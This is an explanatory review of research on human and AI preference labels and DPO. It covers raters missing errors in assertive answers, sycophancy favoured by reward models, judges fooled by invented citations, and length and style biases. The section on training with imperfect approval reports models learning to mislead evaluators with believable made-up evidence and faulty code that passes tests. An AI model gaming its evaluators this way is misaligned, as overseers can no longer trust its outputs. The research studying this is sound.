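For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to look for errors in language models' news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions, and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to look anything up, because workers had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error.

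A separate group gave 900 answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it far less. Crowdworkers missed most of these factual errors and misrepresentations, and the small penalties apply only to the ones they noticed.

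Raters also seem to judge facts partly by their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, the experimenters sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though irrelevance doesn't make an answer false.

### Assertive answers hide factual errors

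To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt. One version told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the subject well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors without seeing the instruction. The three authors then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to respond.

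| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Experts found a factual error in | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the experts. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which were the least accurate by the experts' count, so anyone who used the crowdworkers' figures to choose a style would choose the worst one.

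Hosking and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people are more likely to believe a statement if the writer sounds sure of it. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The experts' figures come from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 with no instruction and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the differences between the three rates could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence for the gap between experts and crowdworkers, and for that gap being wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The experts were also testing the hypothesis themselves, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

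Answers rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may arise because people perceive good answers as more assertive. The experiment did not ask anyone to choose between a true answer and a confident false one.

### Sycophantic answers against corrections

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) set up a choice between correct answers and a convincing wrong one. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's stated view whether or not it is right. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three answers: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a convincing answer that agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as possible, they generated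 4,096 versions and kept the one that an explicit reward model scored highest.

They then scored the answers with the explicit reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant. It scored the sycophantic answer, which was well written but false, higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction are true, so adding an explanation must have raised the score a lot.

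People also sometimes preferred the false answer. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so when they chose the false answer, it was because it convinced them rather than because it flattered them.

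This was a deliberately severe test, because ordinary preference pairs rarely contain the most persuasive of 4,096 falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 real preference pairs from Anthropic's open HH-RLHF dataset. An AI model described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

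Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to assess the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
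|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which agreement was appropriate. This counts against the idea that training on human labels generally teaches models to flatter. More worryingly, the bottom row shows that people strongly favoured answers that endorsed an invalid claim in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly disfavoured such answers.

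The amount of faulty labelling depends on the dataset, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing each dataset by type of claim before training on it. An audit for sycophancy would miss other faults, such as those in the Olmo 3 pairs labelled only by which model wrote the answer.

### What misleads AI judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surface features mislead three AI judges, using pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. For three of the features in the table below, another model had rewritten both answers so that only the incorrect one had the attractive feature, such as a citation of an invented study by a professor at MIT. The length test came from earlier work. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table gives the percentage in which the judge chose the correct answer.

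| AI judge | Length | Assertive wording | Polished formatting | Invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 97.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 51.0 | 74.8 |

Assertive wording, which led crowdworkers to miss many errors, had little effect on these judges. Invented citations had a large effect, and Gemma did no better than chance on that test. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, because both tests drew on the same set of questions about common misconceptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 99% right with assertive wording but only 79% with invented citations.

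The warning in the last column was a sentence in the judge's prompt about this particular bias. Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its first choice. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes on invented citations after the review, compared with 62 after the warning. In a typical failure, the judge recognised during its review that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still considered its original choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

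A false answer to the graphics-card question could cite a real source, Nvidia's own article, which gives an "effective" bandwidth of 554 GB/s.

Explicit reward models, which give no written reasoning, do worse. Each answer in the RM-Bench test comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the "hard" comparisons, the incorrect answer always has the more elaborate style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on these comparisons. Their average accuracy was 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and two of the five scored below 50%.

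In most real pairs, style and correctness probably don't conflict like this. More detailed answers are often better, which is why judging by detail works at all. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measured how much AI judges benefit from this when assessing answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the experimenters raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge's average accuracy can therefore hide very poor performance on pairs where the better-looking answer is wrong.

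Some effects of style are small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. Style accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, though the figure was between 4% and 16% for individual reward models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models and AI judges catch subtle factual errors. It used 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the errors were natural, and others came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. The top models on the benchmark picked the accurate answer between 67% and 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

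The explicit reward model with the best overall score failed on 15.4% of these prompts, meaning that it scored at least one of three false answers at least as high as the true one. DPO uses pairs, which are easier because they contain only one false answer, so this model would fail on between about 5% and 15% of pairs. Malik and colleagues used two language models to label answers as true or false, and kept an answer only if the two agreed. That probably removed many of the errors that are hardest for AI judges to detect, so the real failure rate may be higher.

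### Training a model on imperfect approval

If raters approve of convincing falsehoods, a model trained on their approval could get better at convincing them without getting better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this result with PPO, so any such effect of faulty approval is not unique to DPO.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program. The experimenters tried two reward models for the question task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

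People then had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to judge whether the model's output was correct, and they earned more for correct judgements. The output's correctness barely changed during training, but approval rose in all three set-ups.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
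| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the top row, the evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Finishing one in three minutes would mean reading over 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. So the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and after training its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. In programming, the tuned model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

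In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct. The model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. The model in training did receive the passage, but in a version so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not determine whether its answers were correct. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's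 first author said that limited information was part of the design.

They reran one of the three set-ups, the question task with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage again but kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two set-ups.

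This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and the effects in the table are probably too large. It weakens the argument about labels less. A reward model without access to the passage is the extreme case of a rater who can't check answers ($c = 0$), and in the original experiment it rewarded arguments for sounding good. When it was given the passage, it rewarded arguments for being true. A DPO dataset labelled by raters without access to the relevant facts would have the same weakness.

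### People who say they value accuracy

Raters might care about other things more than accuracy, but they rate accuracy as highly important when asked. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward. They analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of several qualities in an AI answer, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. People gave "factual and informative" answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness at 89.6.

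The feature with the strongest link to people's scores was one that the survey had not asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings added another 1.9. (A taste for length among raters is one possible source of the longer answers that models give after DPO.)

However, people do seem to sincerely reward the accuracy they perceive, and length adds to that perception. Those who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it. When people rated how factual and informative their preferred answer was, longer answers also scored higher, while the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of informative content, made almost no difference. The dataset doesn't measure whether the answers were true, so we can't tell from it how often this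 led people to prefer a false one.

A smaller experiment compared the styles of advice people like with the styles that help them to be right. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight styles. Participants most liked a style that offered plausible but tangential context, but their accuracy improved most with step-by-step explanations and direct statements of the evidence. Each style covered only five claims, and no claim appeared with more than one style, so the claims themselves may explain some of the difference.

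### Experts, more time and search tools

Better raters and better conditions would reduce the problem, as several of the same experiments indicate. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, experts found factual errors about five times as often as crowdworkers did in ordinary answers, and eleven times as often in assertive ones. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the passage questions, so careful readers can evidently settle on an answer. But evaluators with three minutes per question were wrong over 40% of the time, even before the model had any RLHF.

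It is harder to say which improvement matters most, because the experts differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge, motivation and probably the time they took. Search tools alone are clearly not enough, since the crowdworkers were told to use Google and still missed most errors. Skill and effort have limits too, since the programming evaluators were experienced in Python, could run the code and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, but still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones.

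Adding raters helps only if most raters would pick the right answer. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking it, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, as it might be when the wrong answer is a common misconception, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

Clear instructions are an easy way to improve AI judges. The warning about citations raised accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge with detailed written rules for what counts as correct was checked on 500 facts. It correctly marked 92% of those in short answers and 94% of those in long ones. Marking individual facts is a narrower task than deciding which of two whole answers is better.

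The cost of careful human checking depends mostly on the length of the answer. A rater who opens the specifications of both graphics cards can settle that pair in a minute or two. The biographies that Llama-2 70B wrote after standard DPO contained about 60 factual claims each. At one minute per claim, a rater would need two hours to check a pair. At the crowdworkers' rate, that would cost about £26 instead of £0.60, which helps explain why projects that label pairs for truth tend to use automated checkers.

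## What a comparison between two answers teaches about truth

Even if a rater checks every claim, the label records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. If the true answers in a dataset also tend to be the well-written ones, raters who value truth and raters who value good writing could produce the same labels. Truth and good writing are then confounded, meaning the data can't separate their effects.

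### A toy model with two features

Suppose that an answer's hidden score in the Bradley-Terry model is the sum of two parts:

$$r^*=w_p\times\text{polish}+w_t\times\text{truth}$$

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. In this invented example, when two answers differ only in polish, the polished one wins 80% of the time. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so $w_p=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. When they differ only in truth, the true one wins 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so $w_t=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$.

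When these raters compare a polished false answer with a plain true one, the false answer's score is higher by $\ln 4-\ln 1.5\approx 0.98$, which gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. This happens even though the raters value truth, since correcting a false claim always raises an answer's score.

For the graphics-card question, the polished false answer might name the newer RTX 4060 Ti and support the choice with a list of design improvements, while the plain true answer might just be "The 3060 Ti". With these weights, 73% of raters pick the wrong card, and DPO with a small β would amplify that majority.

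So far the raters are partly to blame, because they give polish too much weight. But confounding would remain even if they didn't. Suppose that every pair in the dataset sets a polished true answer against a plain false one. The same raters choose the true answer 86% of the time, which tells us only that the two weights add up to $\ln 6\approx 1.79$. Every row of this table fits the data equally well:

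| Weight on polish | Weight on truth | Polished true answer beats plain false one | Polished false answer beats plain true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 86% | 50% |
| 1.39 | 0.41 | 86% | 73% |
| 1.79 | 0 | 86% | 86% |

Neither more pairs of the same kind nor better raters would help. If raters picked the true answer 99% of the time, the weights would have to add up to 4.6, but the data would still not determine how to divide that total.

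### Which difference the model learns first

When the data don't fully determine the weights, the training process does, and it tends to favour differences that are easy to detect. Im and Li (2024) studied this effect in DPO in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They asked Llama-2-7B whether it would say a given statement. The chosen answer was "Yes" if the statement fitted a particular persona and "No" if it didn't.

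The model's internal representation separates statements that fit a persona from those that don't more widely for some personas, such as agreeableness, than for others, such as belief in total utilitarianism. Im and Li call the distance between the two groups of statements distinguishability. They proved that greater distinguishability allows faster learning when only the model's last layer is trained. In their experiments, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, including when they trained the whole model and when they trained it on two personas at once.

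In their analysis, the first training step follows the average of all the differences in the data, so a larger difference has more influence on the step's direction. The step also moves further along the larger difference. If two differences are unrelated and one is three times the size of the other, the model therefore learns the larger one nine times as fast. If the difference in polish were three times the difference in truth in the confounded dataset above, simple gradient descent would give polish nine tenths of the total weight, and the trained model would prefer the polished falsehood 81% of the time.

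This is only indirect evidence about factual errors. In the persona experiments, the differences were between statements in the prompts, and the answers were always "Yes" or "No". Im and Li did not test whether the difference between a true and a false answer is harder to detect than a difference in style.

### Length as an easy feature

Length is the surface feature that researchers have studied most, at first in RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained explicit reward models on three datasets in which the longer answer won 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. The models' rewards depended on length much more heavily than the preferences in the data did. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. The models had low confidence on most training pairs. Their high-confidence predictions usually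 favoured the longer answer, as did the great majority of their high-confidence mistakes.

Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had apparently learned little except length. On a set of technical questions, it fell only from 70% to 62%, so those pairs evidently contained other information that the model could learn. A language model tuned with the reward model from the balanced technical data gave shorter answers than one tuned in the standard way, and AI judges preferred its answers 57% of the time.

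Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO also amplifies length. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the DPO-tuned model's answers were about twice as long. Most of this growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, stopped improving at the same point.

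Their remedy works like a statistical control for length. It adds $\lambda(|y_c|-|y_r|)$ to the chosen answer's lead in the DPO loss, where $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the lengths in tokens of the chosen and rejected answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair, and it has more to learn when the chosen answer is shorter.

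With this correction, the win rate kept rising through two passes, and the final model beat the standard one with answers just over half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the corrected model was more truthful, because GPT-4 was judging overall quality.

Uneven lengths in the data may not be the only reason DPO favours long answers. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and the implicit reward on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the tuned model's own answers. In a blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho passes on students' reports that DPO can favour long answers even when the chosen and rejected answers don't differ in length. Cho blames training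 on a fixed set of answers instead of fresh ones from the current model, but offers no data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the DPO loss itself. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance.

Some developers now limit length differences in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that larger models write longer answers, so labelling the larger model's answer as the better one also favours length. Its developers limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of their data. In slides for the talk *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) recall that preference tuning improved Olmo 3's scores on hallucination tests but gave "more hallucination vibes", which they attribute to length bias.

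Comparing two answers can also hide problems that build up over many answers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found the phrase "rather than" seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. Raters and reward models both favour the phrase. They conjecture that a rater sees its appeal in a single response but not how tiresome it becomes across a whole text. Raters could miss overconfidence in a similar way, because a confident guess that happens to be right looks like knowledge. A rater would need to see many such answers to notice the guessing.

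### Learning when to trust a source

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied a case in which the training labels left out the property that mattered. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with clues of known strength, then had a source contradict its answer. The model should change its answer if the source is reliable but keep it if the source is no better than chance. It should also resist an assertion made without evidence.

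In the first experiment, some preference pairs rewarded the model for resisting bare assertions and others for accepting a source's testimony. No label depended on whether the source was reliable, so training could not reward the model for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The experimenters could only adjust the weight of the pairs that rewarded acceptance.

| Weight on accepting testimony | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects a source no better than chance |
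|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |

A higher weight made the model more likely to accept claims from both kinds of source. The untrained model could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, and training reduced that ability at every weight.

Yang and Yeung then built new pairs in which the source stated its reliability. The right response was to switch only if the stated reliability exceeded the model's confidence in its first answer. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should persuade a model that is 70% sure, but not one that is 80% sure. The data included both kinds of case, so the model had to compare the two numbers.

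After DPO on the balanced pairs, with an extra term to keep the chosen answers probable, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 50%, so the model needed the contrast with the rejected answers. Accuracy was still 80% when the examples of switching and of keeping came from different questions, so the training pairs did not have to cover both decisions on the same question.

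The model learned to rely on the number a source gave for its own reliability, rather than to judge whether the source was reliable. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim about itself, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training, so a source could mislead it by misstating its reliability. The training pairs had never separated stated reliability from actual reliability.

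### Better maths from weak answers

Comparisons can improve a model's accuracy even when nobody checks the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the "delta") between two answers, even if it could already write an answer as good as the better one.

Geng and Lambert tested DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7%, generated all the chosen answers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 44.4%, generated all the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered it to 70.3%.

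Answers from even weaker models also helped. The Tülu model reached 79.8% when trained with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B (66.2%) and rejected ones from the 0.5B version (39.2%). It also improved on MATH, a harder test, but this is weaker evidence because the models that wrote the chosen answers scored higher on MATH than the Tülu model did.

Geng and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which each model is an arrow, with the truth in one direction and possible errors in many others. DPO moves the model being trained along the difference between the chosen model's arrow and the rejected model's. The better model's arrow points more towards the truth, so the difference also points towards the truth, even if both models are poor. Their errors do little damage if they are unrelated to the errors of the model being trained.

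They proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Suppose the model in training is 80% accurate and two others, 70% and 60% accurate, supply the labels. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs would improve the 80% model.

That estimate assumes the models' errors point in random directions. Language models learn from similar text, so they probably share many misconceptions. If both models would say the 4060 Ti has more bandwidth, the shared error cancels out, and the trained model can learn only style or other facts from the pair. If the model that writes the chosen answers makes this mistake more often than the other one, training pushes the trained model towards the error.

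Something similar may have happened with safety. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier than the 1.5B version to trick into giving harmful answers. After DPO that favoured the 3B model's answers, the Tülu model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Tülu's usual preference data also lowered the score, to 79.1%, so the choice of answers explains at most part of the fall.

DPO can also amplify a purely stylistic difference. Llama 3.2 3B normally used about six bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. Afterwards it used 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning of the original model on the three-heading answers instead reduced the number from about six to 4.4. With DPO, the model had learned that more headings were better.

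### When a pair carries information about correctness

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, someone who could see only that feature would guess the label correctly with probability

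$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

The guess is random when both answers have the feature or neither does. Curci and colleagues apply the formula to style, but it also works for correctness. The table applies it to the pairs from the delta learning experiments, assuming that the models were as accurate on the training prompts as on the tests. PopQA measures recall of facts.

| Chosen over rejected | Test | Accuracy of the two models | Label predictable from correctness | Tülu model before → after |
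|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over 1B | GSM8K | 75.7%, 44.4% | 65.7% | 76.0% → 81.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | GSM8K | 66.2%, 39.2% | 63.5% | 76.0% → 79.8% |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | GSM8K | 77.7%, 66.2% | 55.8% | 76.0% → 83.4% |
| Llama 3B over 1B | PopQA | 19.4%, 13.9% | 52.8% | 29.6% → 30.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | PopQA | 15.4%, 10.1% | 52.7% | 29.6% → 29.9% |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | PopQA | 15.7%, 15.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% → 31.7% |

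For recall, the labels carried almost no information about which answer was correct, and the Tülu model gained at most 2.1 points. In maths, where the labels were more informative, it gained between 3.8 and 7.4 points. The graphics-card question mainly tests recall, so the maths results give little reason to expect DPO to improve answers to it.

Correctness explains only part of the gains, though. The pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B had the smallest accuracy gap on both tests but produced the largest gains. One reason may be that the 3B model sometimes worked through a problem where the 1.5B model just gave an answer. A rater can see this without checking any claims. Working through problems helps a model solve maths questions, but it can't supply a memory specification that the model never learned.

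Style often predicts the preference label better than correctness does. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. For a pair of OLMo 2 models, length barely predicted the label, but a simple classifier using formatting could still pick the chosen maths answer over the rejected one 83% of the time, and every time for another pair of models.

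Pairs of this kind did little to improve the models that Curci and colleagues trained. The average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT fell by 0.14 points, while the original dataset, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, raised it by 4.80. Across their experiments, reward accuracy was about 27% higher with the single-pair data, so training appeared to go better even though it was less useful. Using nine models to write the answers, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models tested. This supports the idea that the models were learning the style of particular writers, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments didn't remove the stylistic differences directly.

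These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised the average score of a larger OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0 with answers from a single pair of models. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and their data differed in length. In the delta learning pairs, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, perhaps because the weakest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that had been cut off. Neither study establishes which of these differences matters.

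Labels based on an answer's content may carry more information about truth than labels based on which model wrote it. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs, and it agreed with the labels based on model size 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average score but a higher score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions (62.4% compared with 57.7%). It also made the model's answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favours longer answers.

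A pair gives information about correctness only if one answer is right where the other is wrong, and the right one is labelled as preferred. The graphics-card pair meets this condition when its label is correct. Its answers differ only in the card's name, so a difference in polish can't explain the preference. But the pair would also fit the false rule that older cards always have more bandwidth. To rule that out, the dataset needs other pairs in which the newer card is the right answer.

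The same approach works for polish. Suppose that the true answer is the polished one in half of the toy model's pairs, and the false answer is the polished one in the other half. If the true answer wins equally often in both halves, only a weight of zero on polish fits the data.

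## How DPO's built-in reward responds to wording

Balanced pairs can show a model that it should favour correct answers regardless of polish, but the model also has to apply that lesson to answers worded differently from those in its training data. DPO may be worse at this than RLHF because of the way it computes its reward. The evidence concerns the implicit reward (the second sense of "prefers") and comes mostly from comparisons with explicit reward models.

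In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of reward from the same language model and trained them on the same pairs with the same loss, so that only the formula for the reward differed.

### Representations and tokens

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To predict the next token, the model compares the representation of the text so far with a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and gives higher probabilities to tokens that match better.

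An explicit reward model takes the representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and the complete answer, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights $u$:

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens instead.

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer, $\bar y$. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that training changes only the last layer (the weights $u$ or the token lists) and leaves the representations fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

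$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\bar x$ is the other answer's prompt. The reward rises if the new answer's representation is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. The two answers don't need to share any words.

For the implicit reward, the formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the chosen and rejected answers. Each comparison depends on how similar the preceding text is and on whether the two tokens are the same. If a token matches one in the chosen answer and the preceding text is similar, the reward goes up. If the tokens differ but either would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms, the reward tends to go down.

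In an invented example, a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no". The last column gives the effect of one small training step, in arbitrary units.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | +0.7 |
| no | 20% | −1.3 |
| sure | 20% | −0.3 |
| never | 10% | −0.3 |

The step adds one unit to the raw score of "yes" and subtracts one from "no". Probabilities must sum to 1, and because "yes" started out more probable than "no", the other answers lose a little. "Sure" loses as much as "never", even though it means the same as "yes". An explicit reward model would raise "sure" relative to "never" if it represented "sure" as more similar to "yes".

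### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They again assumed fixed representations. They also assumed that every training answer is a single token, that both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the training steps are small enough. The answers in the test pairs are also single tokens, and none of them appeared in training.

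Under these conditions, the implicit reward gets exactly 50% of the test pairs right, counting a tie as half. More training or better representations don't help. Each token has its own list of numbers in the last layer, and training never changes the lists for answers outside the training data. The rewards of two such answers to the same prompt therefore always rise or fall by the same amount and stay tied. The explicit model eventually ranks new answers correctly if the boundary that best separates the chosen from the rejected training answers also separates the new ones.

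The theorem's assumptions are strict. Real answers are long and consist mostly of tokens that occur somewhere in the training data, and real training also changes the representations. The theorem is about new answers rather than new prompts. Im and Li proved that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same.

### A test with paraphrased answers

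Razin and colleagues tested whether the problem appears in full training. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and updated every layer.

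The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The experimenters then paraphrased the answers. Agreement became "My response would be certainly" or "My response would be absolutely", and disagreement became "I lean toward not really" or "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly. Changing β or the learning rate made little difference to the implicit rewards' accuracy.

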